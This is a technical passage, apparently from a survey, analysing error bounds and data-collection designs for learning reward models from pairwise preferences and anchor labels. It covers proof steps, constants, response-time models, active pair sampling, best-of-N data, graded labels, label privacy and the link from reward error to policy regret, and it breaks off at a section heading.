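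Let R be a candidate's distance from the truth, measured as the sum of its errors in r and g. On a single record, the difference between the candidate's loss and the true functions' loss has a root-mean-square of at most a constant times R. The average difference over n records therefore fluctuates by about R/√n, as it does for a single neural network.

The bound must hold for all candidates at once, so the proof groups those with R between s/2 and s into a shell. Any two of them are at most 2s apart, so their coefficient vectors lie in a ball of radius proportional to s. A set of at most (C/ε)^(2K) functions therefore covers the shell to within εs. Chaining, which adds up the fluctuations over finer and finer covers, then shows that the expected largest fluctuation on the shell is of order s·√(K/n) + K/n.

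The printed proof covers the coefficient vectors with a ball of fixed radius, which would leave an extra factor of log(1/s) in the entropy, but using the smaller ball removes that factor. Chaining also requires functions that are close on the sample, whereas the printed cover makes them close on average over the population. For splines, the two kinds of closeness agree up to a constant once n is well above K·log K, so this gap matters only when the sieve is large relative to the sample size.

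To get from an average to a bound with high probability, the proof uses Talagrand's inequality. *Nonparametric Estimation For Censored Circular Data* (2025) gives it in a convenient form. Let Z be the largest absolute fluctuation over a class of functions with values between −M₁ and M₁. If H is an upper bound on the expected value of Z, and v an upper bound on the variance of each function, then

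P(Z ≥ H + ξ) ≤ exp( −nξ² / (2(v + 4HM₁) + 6M₁ξ) ).

Localisation improves the bound because the variance v is in the denominator. For n = 10,000, M₁ = 1, v = 0.01 (a shell at distance 0.1) and H = 0.007, Z exceeds H by at most 0.006 with probability 95%. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the variance, gives 0.027 for a single function with the same range.

On a shell of radius s, the fluctuation of the average loss is therefore at most

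C · [ s·√((K + t)/n) + (K + t)/n ]

with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). Fang and colleagues apply this once to the comparisons and once to the anchor labels, which explains the failure probability of 2e^(−t).

### Peeling

Peeling, an idea that *Testing the order of a model* credits to Huber, splits the whole class into shells, each with twice the radius of the one before. We don't know in advance which shell contains the estimate, but we can rule out the distant ones because each time the radius doubles, the expected excess loss grows by a factor of four and the noise only by a factor of two.

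The numbers below are for K = 50, a million records, a curvature of 0.5 and all other constants equal to 1, with true functions that belong to the sieve. They leave out the smaller noise term K/n.

| Distance from the truth | Expected excess loss, at least | Fluctuation, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 | 2.0 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.0071 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.0078 | 0.0018 |
| 0.031 to 0.063 | 0.00049 | 0.00044 |
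| 0.016 to 0.031 | 0.00012 | 0.00022 |

The estimate cannot lie in a shell where the excess loss is larger than the fluctuation, because its loss on the sample would then exceed that of the true functions. This rules out every distance above 0.031. Without localisation, we would have to allow for the largest fluctuation, 0.028, at every distance, and could conclude only that the estimate lies within 0.24 of the truth. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) uses the same step for a very different estimator. There, the estimate can lie in the j-th shell only if one of three noise terms exceeds a threshold proportional to 4^j.

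The noise bounds must hold on all shells at once, so their failure probabilities add up. With J shells, Fang and colleagues replace t by t + log J in each bound. In the example, ten shells cover all distances from 0.007 to 4, and log 10 = 2.3 is small next to K = 50. In general log J grows like log log n, and the printed theorem omits it. *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference* (2020) has a similar term in one of its proofs, calls it an artefact and removes it with a different argument. Another option is to require smaller failure probabilities on the outer shells, where the curvature is large enough to offset the larger noise bounds that result. *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ₁-penalized Huber's M-estimator* (2019) gives the k-th shell a failure probability proportional to k^(−1−ε) for some ε > 0. These probabilities have a finite sum however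 many shells there are, so the correction is a constant.

### Closing the argument

When the true functions are not in the sieve, we compare the estimate with their best approximation there, (r_K, g_K), whose distance from the truth is at most a constant times a_K = K^(−α_r/d) + K^(−α_g/d). Since the estimate minimises the sample loss, its sample loss is no higher than that of (r_K, g_K). Replacing the sample losses with expected losses adds one fluctuation term to this inequality for each pair of functions, the estimate and (r_K, g_K).

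Write R̂ for the distance of the estimate from the truth, and Δ for (1/λ)·√((K + t)/n_pref) + √((K + t)/n_anc). Curvature bounds the expected excess loss of the estimate from below, and the other results bound everything else from above:

λc·R̂² ≤ C · [ (1 + λ)·a_K² + λΔ·a_K + λΔ·R̂ + λΔ² ].

Dividing by λc leaves a quadratic inequality in R̂. Solving it bounds R̂ by a constant times √(1 + 1/λ)·a_K + Δ, which is the theorem's bound.

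The proof of the last term, λΔ², assumes that λ is at most 1, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. For larger λ, the same argument works with 1/√λ in place of 1/λ in front of the preference term.

### Choosing K

Let α be the smaller of α_r and α_g, and n_min the smaller of the two sample sizes. For a fixed λ, the bound is of order K^(−α/d) + √(K/n_min). The two terms are equal when K^((2α+d)/d) = n_min, so

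K ≍ n_min^(d/(2α+d)), and the error is of order n_min^(−α/(2α+d)).

The symbol ≍ means equality up to constant factors. For α = 2, d = 4 and 10,000 records of each kind, this gives K = 100, and both terms are 0.1. With K = 25 the terms are 0.2 and 0.05, and with K = 400 they are 0.05 and 0.2. Choosing K four times too large or too small raises the total only from 0.2 to 0.25, so a rough guess at the smoothness is good enough here.

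The rougher of the two functions sets the rate for both. Suppose d = 4, the mean has smoothness 4, and the log standard deviation has smoothness 1. The theorem then gives the rate n_min^(−1/6) for the sum of the errors. If the standard deviation were known, one could estimate the mean alone at the faster rate n_min^(−1/3). The theorem doesn't show whether this is possible when the standard deviation is rough and unknown.

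The bound doesn't depend on the number of votes per comparison. The proof assumes only that each label is between 0 and 1 and that its expected value is the preference probability, so a pair with a hundred votes counts no more in the bound than a pair with one.

### What the comparisons contribute

In this proof, comparisons add noise and no curvature. If one drops them and minimises the anchor loss alone, the same steps give

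‖r̂ − r*‖ + ‖ĝ − g*‖ ≤ C · [ K^(−α_r/d) + K^(−α_g/d) + √((K + t)/n_anc) ],

which is smaller than the bound for the joint estimate. With a million anchor labels and a thousand comparisons, the theorem's rate depends on the thousand, while the anchor labels alone would give the rate for a million. The theorem therefore doesn't show that preference data help to estimate the mean or the variance, and the dependence on n_min is not evidence that both datasets are necessary.

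In large samples, comparisons help if they are weighted correctly. Suppose two responses both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the thresholds are −1 and 1. If n people give anchor labels to each response, the standard error of the estimated gap between the means is about 1.65/√n. If another n people compare the two responses, it falls to about 1.21/√n. Because the means are equal, the comparisons add no information about the standard deviations.

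The negative log-likelihood of all the labels is n_pref times the preference loss plus n_anc times the anchor loss. The joint estimate is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate only when the weight λ is n_anc/n_pref, or n_anc/(m·n_pref) if each comparison has m independent votes. With this weight and a correct model, adding comparisons cannot increase the large-sample variance. Fang and colleagues call their estimate a maximum likelihood estimate for every λ and choose λ separately, using 0.1 for language models and 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01 in their simulation.

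These small weights make the bound useless. For λ = 0.01, K = 50 and 10,000 comparisons, the preference term is 100·√(50/10,000) ≈ 7.1 before multiplying by C, but the total error can never exceed 4 if all functions lie between −1 and 1. The term is 0.7 for λ = 0.1 and 71 for λ = 0.001.

A small λ also changes the best K, which becomes (λ·n_pref)^(d/(2α+d)) when the preference term is the larger of the two stochastic terms. For α = 2, d = 4 and λ = 0.01, the 10,000 comparisons count as 100, and the best K is 10 instead of 100. The sum in brackets falls from 11 to 6.4, which is still more than the largest possible error.

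Some dependence on λ is unavoidable, because the origin and the unit cannot be identified without the anchors. But the factor 1/λ is too pessimistic for large samples. Consider a direction in which one comparison carries information v and one response with anchor labels carries information w. With one vote per pair, the preference loss has curvature v in that direction and its gradient has noise variance v/n_pref, so the gradient is less noisy where the loss is flatter. The comparisons contribute v/(n_pref·(v + λw)²) to the variance of the estimate. This is at most 1/(4λw·n_pref) for any v, so the error grows like 1/√λ. For λ = 0.01 that is a factor of 10 instead of 100. Fang and colleagues get the larger factor because they bound the preference noise without using its link to the curvature.

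### Is the rate optimal?

Fang and colleagues call the rate n_min^(−α/(2α+d)) optimal because it matches Stone's minimax rate for regression. But Stone's result is for a different problem, in which one observes noisy values of the function itself, and Fang and colleagues don't prove a lower bound for anchor labels and comparisons.

For the mean, a short argument fills part of this gap. A statistician who saw the value that each judge gave to each response, instead of the labels, could compute every anchor label and every comparison, and so could imitate any estimator that uses the labels. Estimating r from the values is ordinary regression with normal noise, so Stone's lower bound applies, with the total number of values as the sample size.

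When the two datasets are of similar size and the mean is the rougher function, the lower bound matches the theorem's rate, so no estimator can have a faster one. When one dataset is much larger, the two rates differ, because the lower bound depends on the total number of values and the theorem's rate depends on the size of the smaller dataset. Using only the anchors matches the lower bound if comparisons are scarce, but the best rate is still an open question if anchors are scarce. In that case, the many comparisons might determine the shape of both functions at prompts with four or more responses, so that the anchors would only need to fix the origin and the unit.

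### The size of the constant

The curvature constant c has an explicit formula, so one can check whether the theorem gives a useful number. For B_Θ = 1 and thresholds at −1 and 1, M is 2e ≈ 5.44 and φ(M) is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With δ = 0.736, L² is about 811. The result is

c = φ(M)²/(2L²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The theorem gives a rate but no usable bound at any sample size anyone could collect. Its constant C is proportional to the product of 1/c, which is about 7 × 10¹⁶, and the constants from the noise bounds. Even if those constants were all 1, getting the anchor term below 1 for K = 50 would take about 2 × 10³⁵ responses with anchor labels. For B_Θ = 2, the curvature constant is about 4 × 10⁻²²¹.

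Most of this comes from the proof, but some of it reflects a real lack of information. For a response with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculating the Fisher information directly gives a curvature of about 0.37 for the mean and 0.54 for the log standard deviation. The least favourable case within the same limits is a response with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.37. This response fails the lower threshold about once in 37 million judgements, so in practice the labels show only whether it passes the upper one. That single probability cannot determine both the mean and the standard deviation, and the curvature falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

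The remaining factor of almost 10¹² is slack. Pinsker's inequality gives the same bound for equal shifts in the probability of a rare outcome and a common one, although a change from one in 37 million to two in 37 million is much easier to detect than an equal change near 50%. This adds a factor of about 37 million. Combining the worst case of each step adds another factor of about 24,000, because no single response is the worst case for all of them. The class-wide minimum also matters much less if few responses have both means near the thresholds and small spreads, because estimation depends on the average curvature over responses.

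The constant also depends on the thresholds, which can be too close together or too far out. Fisher information shows how much either mistake costs for a response with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Thresholds | Information about the mean | Information about the log standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.74 | 1.08 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Exact value observed | 1 | 2 |

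With well-placed thresholds, two coarse labels keep 74% of the information that the exact value would give about the mean, and 54% of what it would give about the spread. Placing the thresholds close together hardly reduces the information about the mean but loses most of the information about the spread. The figure of 10⁻¹⁷ therefore has little to do with how hard the estimation problem is.

### The simulation

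Fang and colleagues also test the method on simulated data with known functions. They represent each prompt and each response by ten numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The true mean is a bilinear function of prompt and response plus a smaller nonlinear part, and the true standard deviation lies between 0.01 and 3. They generate votes and anchor labels from the Gaussian reward model and split the data into 10,000 records for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

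The paper's main description of the data gives five votes per pair, but its implementation details give ten. At even odds, the standard error of the vote share is 0.22 with five votes and 0.16 with ten, so anyone repeating the experiment would first have to determine which number is correct.

The experiments compare a Bradley–Terry model, a Gaussian model without anchors and the Gaussian model with two anchors, each a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Over 20 random seeds, the model with anchors has the best overall results for accuracy, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) and the correlation of the estimated means and standard deviations with the true ones. Plots of estimated against true values support the claim that two anchors suffice to recover both functions, but the models trained only on comparisons do not recover them.

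The advantage grows as the share of available anchor labels rises from 10% to 100%. Performance declines gradually as the probability of moving an anchored response to one of the two wrong categories rises to 40%, but it stays clearly above that of the Gaussian model without anchors.

The theorem does not cover corrupted labels, and their effect does not average out. With 40% corruption and thresholds at −1 and 1, a response with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would get an estimated standard deviation of 1.58, even with unlimited anchor labels. A response with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 would get an estimated mean of 0.52 and an estimated standard deviation of 1.88. The corruption pulls the means towards the middle and inflates the standard deviations, but in this example it preserves the order of the means. Correlation and accuracy depend mostly on order, so they can stay high even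 when the estimated values are wrong.

Even with clean labels, correlation also fails to detect the errors that the anchors are supposed to prevent. Adding a constant to all estimated means, or multiplying them all by 2, leaves their correlation with the true means unchanged. Fang and colleagues select λ by the preference loss on the validation data. That loss doesn't depend on the origin or the unit, so it doesn't detect these errors either.

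The model with anchors also has more labels than the other models, so some advantage is expected. A fourth model trained only on anchors would have shown how much the comparisons contribute, which the theorem does not determine.

The simulation does not test the rate, because the number of comparisons is fixed. The set-up would also be poorly suited to such a test. The inputs have 20 dimensions, so for α = 2 the predicted error falls like n^(−1/12), and halving it requires 4,096 times as much data. The true functions have derivatives of every order, so no particular α applies to them. The true mean function and the inputs are also unbounded, contrary to the theorem's assumptions.

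A proper test would use one or two bounded features, true functions of known and limited smoothness, and a spline sieve with K proportional to n^(d/(2α+d)). For d = 1 and α = 2, the root-mean-square error should then fall by a factor of about 6.3 when both samples grow from 1,000 to 100,000. Changing n_pref and n_anc separately would show whether the smaller sample limits the accuracy. Repeating the test for several values of λ would show whether the error grows like 1/λ, like 1/√λ or hardly at all.

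## Choosing pairs and adding richer labels to need fewer comparisons

The bounds so far take the compared pairs and their yes-or-no labels as given. They get worse when reward gaps are large, because comparisons with a predictable winner provide little information. Developers can often change how they collect the data, by recording more than the choice itself or by choosing more informative pairs.

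### Response times

People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) model this tendency with the EZ diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a judge accumulates evidence until it reaches a barrier at +1 or −1. The evidence follows a Brownian motion with drift r, the reward gap between the two responses. The data consist of the choice Y, which is 1 or −1, and the decision time T.

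The model gives a preference probability of σ(2r), so the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 2r. The mean decision time is t = tanh(r)/r, which is 1 for equal rewards and 0.2 at r = 5. The mean of Y is tanh(r), and therefore

r = E[Y]/E[T].

At large gaps, E[Y] is almost exactly 1 and barely changes, but the mean time keeps falling roughly like 1/r.

One could estimate the mean time first and then minimise (Y − r·t̂)². But if t̂ is 10% too high, the estimated gap will be 9% too low. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise the average of

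(Y − (T − t̂)·r̃ − r·t̂)²,

where r̃ is a rough first estimate of the gap, for example from logistic regression on the choices. With unlimited data on one pair, the minimiser is r* + (r̃ − r*)(t̂ − t*)/t̂, where r* and t* are the true values. The error is thus proportional to the product of the two preliminary errors. If t̂ is 10% too high and r̃ is 20% too high, the final estimate is only 1.8% too high. Statisticians call such a loss Neyman-orthogonal, meaning that small errors in the preliminary estimates have no first-order effect.

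In the diffusion model, the evidence Y at the barrier equals r·T plus the accumulated Brownian noise, so Y − r·T is noise with variance E[T] = t. For a single pair, the estimate of r after n comparisons therefore has large-sample variance 1/(n·t) = r/(n·tanh(r)). The logistic estimator has variance cosh²(r)/n. At r = 1, n times the variance is 1.31 with decision times and 2.38 without. At r = 5, the values are 5.0 and 5,507.

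The table gives these variances on the Bradley–Terry scale and the number of judgements of one pair needed for a standard error of 0.1.

| r in the diffusion model | Bradley–Terry gap | Choices only | Choices and times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 509 | 433 |
| 1 | 2 | 952 | 525 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2 million | 2,000 |

For a linear reward with several features, the asymptotic covariance of the orthogonal estimate is never larger than that of the logistic estimate, whatever the mix of pairs. Sawarni and colleagues also prove a finite-sample bound for general classes of reward functions, in which the main term is polynomial in the largest gap. If r̃ comes from logistic regression, the error in this preliminary estimate can still introduce an exponential factor, but for a fixed number of weights that factor multiplies a term of order 1/n² instead of 1/n. The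 proof requires a bounded loss, so they cap very long decision times, which introduces a small bias.

The recorded time also includes reading and perceiving the options. Sawarni and colleagues treat this delay as known and describe their loss as only second-order sensitive to errors in it. For the loss above, a constant error has more than a second-order effect. If all recorded times are 0.1 too long and t̂ fits them, the estimate is E[Y]/(t + 0.1), which turns a true gap of 5 into 3.3. With long written answers, reading time depends on the text and may far exceed decision time. The paper's experiments don't test this, because even the one on a real text-to-image dataset uses choices and times simulated from the diffusion model.

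### Comparing responses in stages

Without response times, measuring a large reward gap directly takes many judgements, but measuring it through intermediate responses can take far fewer. If three other responses divide a Bradley–Terry gap of 10 into four steps of 2.5, about 23,000 judgements spread over the steps give the same precision as 2.2 million judgements of the original pair. The difficulty is finding the intermediate responses without knowing the rewards.

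*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SE-POPO, an algorithm that improves a policy, the language model that produces the responses, over about R_max intervals, where R_max is the reward range. Each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from a sampler that stays fixed during the interval. After each label, the algorithm refits the policy to the comparisons, with a bonus for policies that would often beat the sampler if the rewards they imply were correct. This bonus makes the algorithm try responses whose quality is still uncertain. At the end of the interval, the policy becomes the sampler for the next interval.

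When the sampler is weak, the labels barely show whether the policy can still improve. Suppose the sampler's response has reward 0, the policy's has reward 5 and the best possible one has reward 10. Against the sampler's response, the policy's wins 99.3% of comparisons and the best one would win 99.995%. Once the sampler also produces responses with reward 5, the policy's response wins 50% and the best one would win 99.3%. Chen and colleagues prove that when the reward of the policy's response exceeds that of the sampler's by at most 1, the policy's shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win rate. When the sampler is far behind, each interval improves the sampler by a constant amount.

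The resulting guarantee is finite-sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's expected reward is within ε of the best after a number of comparisons of order

d·R_max⁷·log(M/δ)/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of candidate reward functions. This bounds the quality of the policy and not the error of the reward. The algorithm can avoid the exponential factor because it never has to measure a large gap precisely. The theorem assumes that the preference probabilities themselves are linear in d features, which is generally false when the reward is linear and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. An appendix extends the result to a more general measure of complexity.

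A degree-seven polynomial can also be large. R_max⁷ is larger than e^(R_max) for every range from 2 to 21, so with constants left out, the new bound is smaller than one that grows like e^(R_max) only for very wide ranges. It is smaller than a bound that grows like e^(2·R_max) from a range of about 7.

One of their experiments isolates the choice of sampler by running an existing algorithm for three rounds, drawing either both responses from the current policy or one of them from the initial model. The final win rates against the initial model are similar, at 91.2% and 89.4%, but the average rewards are −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's main results show that the printed table swaps these two rewards.) The gain from SE-POPO itself is smaller. Its win rate on held-out prompts is 73.3%, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for the two baseline algorithms.

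### Sampling pairs for the policy's benefit

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs of responses so that fitting the labels also improves the policy as directly as possible. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy π on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward, where π_ref is a reference model and β is a positive constant. With probability 1/2, PILAF draws both responses from the current policy. Otherwise, it draws one from a version of the policy that exaggerates its differences from the reference model and the other from a version that reduces them.

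The theoretical version of PILAF uses exact mixing probabilities and weights. Together, they make each pair's effective frequency equal to its frequency under the policy times a multiple of 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ), where Δ is the pair's currently estimated gap. The sum 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ) is one over the curvature of the log-loss. PILAF therefore samples pairs with large estimated gaps more often, by just enough to offset the lower curvature of their loss, whereas SE-POPO is designed to avoid such pairs. A gradient step on the log-loss then moves the policy in the direction that increases its value fastest, up to a second-order error, where value is the expected true reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model.

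The statistical guarantee is asymptotic. The covariance of the estimated parameters is at most C₁·Σ⁻¹/n, where Σ is the covariance of the reward's gradient under the optimal policy. Σ also describes how sharply the value falls as the parameters move away from the optimum, so the estimate is most precise in the directions where errors reduce the value most. The shortfall in value is then of order d/n.

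C₁ has to grow with the reward gaps, although Feng and colleagues call it a universal constant. Suppose the optimal policy chooses equally often between two responses whose rewards differ by 5. Under any sampling method, a comparison of the two can't provide more information than a single label at that gap, so C₁ must be at least 37. For a gap of 10, it must be over 5,000. PILAF directs the comparisons towards errors that matter to the policy, but it doesn't remove the factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap.

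In experiments with the sampling method PILAF, a reward model labels the pairs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and Llama-3.1-8B is trained on these labels. When the data is collected in large batches, PILAF reaches the final rewards of the other sampling methods with about 40% less training and correspondingly fewer labels. Generating a pair with PILAF takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

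### Best-of-N pairs

In many preference datasets, the way developers select the pairs also determines the labels. A language model generates N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with either the worst response or a random rejected one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward function a Bradley–Terry fit to such data estimates, assuming that the judge always identifies the best response.

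The answer is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw from the same language model. Let F be the share of the model's responses that a given response equals or beats. If no single response is common, the fitted reward tends to

(N − 1)·log F,

plus a constant for each prompt. If the rejected response is the worst of another N independent draws, the target is (N − 1)·log(F/(1 − F)).

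Both formulas depend only on rank. With a random rejected response, the gap between a response at the 90th percentile and the median response is 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16, whether their true rewards differ by 0.01 or by 100. A finite-sample bound therefore limits the fitted reward's distance from this target, not from the true reward. The target still preserves the true ranking of responses to each prompt.

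In practice, the rejected response comes from the same N candidates as the best one. The better response then wins every comparison, so the estimated reward gaps stay finite only if the developer restricts the reward function. For a bounded convex class of reward functions, Pukdee and colleagues show that the mean squared difference between these gaps and those in the independent case is at most of order 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is chosen at random. The difference shrinks exponentially in N when the rejected response is the worst of the N candidates.

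A larger N makes the target's gaps wider, roughly in proportion to N, so the estimated ranking can tolerate larger errors. But it also concentrates the comparisons on fewer kinds of pair. The paper's finite-sample theorem combines the two effects for independent rejected responses. For a fixed set of test pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share that the fitted reward ranks correctly is at least

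P( |log(F/F′)| ≥ k + M/N ) − D·Comp/(N²k²λ), for every k > 0.

F and F′ are the quantiles of the two responses in a test pair, M and D are constants, and Comp is a complexity term that shrinks as the sample grows. The connectivity λ measures how well the training pairs cover differences in reward that matter on the test pairs. The theorem requires the target to lie in a class with a fixed bound. This requirement cannot hold for every N, because the target's gaps grow with N.

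Pukdee and colleagues emphasise that λ can fall exponentially in N, but its limit depends on how the rejected response is chosen. With random rejected responses, the comparison graph approaches a star centred on the best response as N grows. This star connects all the responses, so λ levels off above zero. With worst-of-N responses, only the comparison between the best and worst responses remains in the limit, and the data contain no information about the responses in between.

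They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the main constraint. On simulated data with 131,072 records, N = 2 is up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8, but a larger N is more accurate for small samples. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts for language models, 2,048 records with N = 16 give the same accuracy as 8,192 records with N = 2, and a small N never became more accurate than a large one.

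This advice counts each best-of-N selection as one label. The paper justifies this count partly by claiming that at most log₂ N pairwise comparisons can find the best candidate, but log₂ N is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, since every other candidate has to lose once. The 2,048 records with N = 16 would take 30,720 pairwise judgements, compared with 8,192 for the larger dataset with N = 2. A large N saves labour only if judges can pick the best of many candidates at a glance, which is more plausible for images than for long texts.

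The developer can also change which responses the language model generates. The target gap between two responses widens when more generated responses fall between them in quality. In an experiment on safety data, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, but adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

### Graded labels and ties

Judges can often say how much better one response is than another, but developers may not use this information. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the developers of Llama 3 collected four levels of preference, merged the top two and discarded the other two. The paper instead converts each grade to a number Z between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and uses Z in the log-loss in place of the yes-or-no label, as Fang and colleagues do with vote shares.

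Its one assumption about judges is that the average of Z for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Unlike anchor labels, these grades still describe a pair, so they don't fix the origin of the reward.

The loss is linear in Z, so under this assumption its expected value is the same for graded and binary labels, and only the noise differs. Tossing a coin that comes up 1 with probability Z turns a graded label into a binary one, which adds noise but no information. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that graded labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random signs. The result is an inequality that holds at every sample size, but it doesn't quantify the reduction, and the rate stays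 the same.

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. A binary label then has variance 0.16. If labels can be 0, 0.5 or 1, a judge could still average 0.8 by answering 0.5 in 40% of cases and 1 in the rest, which reduces the variance to 0.06. With five equally spaced levels, the judge could answer 0.75 in 80% of cases and 1 in the rest, which reduces it to 0.01. In large samples, the variance of the estimated gap is proportional to the variance of the label, so one five-level label from this judge would be as informative as 16 binary ones.

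That gain depends on judges estimating what other people think. If everyone mildly prefers the first response and honestly answers "slightly better", the average label is 0.75, even though 100% of people prefer that response. The estimated gap then tends to 1.10, and more labels won't correct it.

The experiments simulate labels that satisfy the assumption. For a small Llama model, accuracy on a separate benchmark rises from 76.7% with binary labels to 81.0% with five-level labels, close to the 81.9% with exact preference probabilities. Replacing a quarter of 32,768 binary records with ties raises accuracy on held-out data from 92.2% to 93.4%, but this difference is within the variation between runs. If all the records are ties, training fails because a constant reward fits them perfectly.

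### The cost of private labels

A preference label can reveal a judge's opinions, but protecting it makes the data less informative. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024) calculate this loss of information for linear rewards. They use label differential privacy, under which changing one label can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε. Some versions add a small allowance to this limit. A smaller ε means more privacy.

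Under local privacy, each judge randomises the label before anyone else sees it, reporting the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite one otherwise. For ε = 1, 27% of the labels are wrong. Minimising the usual log-loss on these labels would pull the estimated gaps towards zero, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract a multiple of the loss for the opposite label. This makes the expected loss proportional to the expected loss on clean labels.

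With probability at least 1 − α, the error in the covariance norm is at most of order

(1/γ) · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √((d + log(1/α))/n),

apart from a regularisation term. They also prove that for large n the expected squared error of every locally private estimator is at least of order d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n). The two bounds agree in their dependence on d, n and ε, and differ by the curvature factor 1/γ. For the same upper bound as with clean labels, one needs 4.7 times as many comparisons at ε = 1 and about 400 times as many at ε = 0.1.

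Under central privacy, a trusted developer sees the true labels and adds random noise once, to the loss function. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, the error in the weights themselves is at most of order

(L/(κγ)) · [ 1/√n + √(d·log(1/δ))/(εn) ],

up to logarithmic factors. Here L bounds the length of the feature vectors, κ measures coverage and δ is the small allowance in the privacy definition. The second term, the cost of privacy, shrinks faster than the first. For d = 10, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, it is 83% of the first term at 10,000 comparisons but only 8% at a million, with constants left out. The lower bound for the squared error is of order d²/(nL²) + d/(n²(ε + δ)²). Even with the best possible coverage, the two bounds on the cost of privacy differ by a factor of about d, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues leave open which is right.

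The definition protects only a single label. In a dataset like PRISM, where each person supplies about 28 comparisons, the guarantee for all of one person's labels together weakens from ε to about 28ε.

### Checking the assumptions about judges

None of the experiments in these papers collected new human judgements, but a developer could test most of the behavioural assumptions by collecting many judgements on each pair in a small sample.

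The diffusion model makes two predictions that can be tested without knowing the rewards. First, given the height of the barriers, the share of judges who prefer one response determines r, which then determines the mean decision time. Second, on any one pair, judges who choose the less popular response should take as long on average as those who choose the more popular one. If either prediction fails, the variances in the table no longer apply. The reading delay must be measured separately, for example by timing how long judges take to read the answers.

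To check graded labels, one can ask one random group of judges for grades and another for plain choices on the same pairs, then compare the average grade with the share of judges who chose each response. For best-of-N data, a second judge can repeat some selections, although agreement does not rule out errors that both judges share. SE-POPO, PILAF and the calculation with intermediate responses all use the Bradley–Terry model for both near and distant pairs. Under this model, if 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% should prefer A to C.

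If software does the randomising, local privacy requires no extra assumption about how people judge, because the developer knows the exact probability that a label was flipped.

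## From an error in the reward to a loss in the policy

A developer estimates a reward in order to choose a policy, so the error that ultimately matters is regret, the true reward lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one. The easiest policy to analyse gives the response with the highest estimated reward to each prompt. A short proof turns an error bound for the reward model into a regret bound for this policy, provided that the error is measured over every response the policy could give.

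### A bound that covers every response

At one prompt, let y* be the truly best response, ŷ the response with the highest estimate, and e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) the error for response y. The regret at this prompt is

r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) = [r̂(y*) − r̂(ŷ)] + e(ŷ) − e(y*).

The bracket is never positive, because ŷ has the highest estimate. The regret is therefore at most e(ŷ) − e(y*), and the difference between two numbers is at most √2 times the root of the sum of their squares. Adding the squared errors of all the other responses can only make that sum larger. Averaging over prompts then gives

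regret ≤ √2 · ‖r̂ − r*‖,

where the norm is the one that Luo and colleagues use, which counts every response to a prompt equally. The factor √2 cannot be smaller. If the model underrates the best response by ε and overrates another by ε, and the true gap is just under 2ε, the policy loses almost 2ε while the norm is √2·ε.

### When the policy leaves the data

Most error bounds control only an average of the error over the responses in the data. The earlier estimate, which is wrong by 10 on one response in 10,000 and perfect on the rest, has a root-mean-square error of only 0.1. If that one response has a true reward of −9.9 and all the others have 0, its estimated reward is 0.1, the highest of all. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward then always gives that response and loses 9.9.

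Coverage describes how much larger the reward model's error can be under a policy than under the data. Let μ be the distribution of responses in the data and π a policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under π is at most √C(π) times the root-mean-square error under μ, where C(π) is the average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over responses from π. If a policy always gives a response that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, then C(π) = 10,000, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 under μ can become an average error of 10 under π.

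The regret bound requires this factor for both the best policy and the chosen one. The chosen policy is the harder case, because maximising the estimated reward selects for responses whose reward the model overestimates. Fluri and colleagues (2024) state the problem in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: low training error does not guarantee low regret.

### A greedy policy that more data does not help

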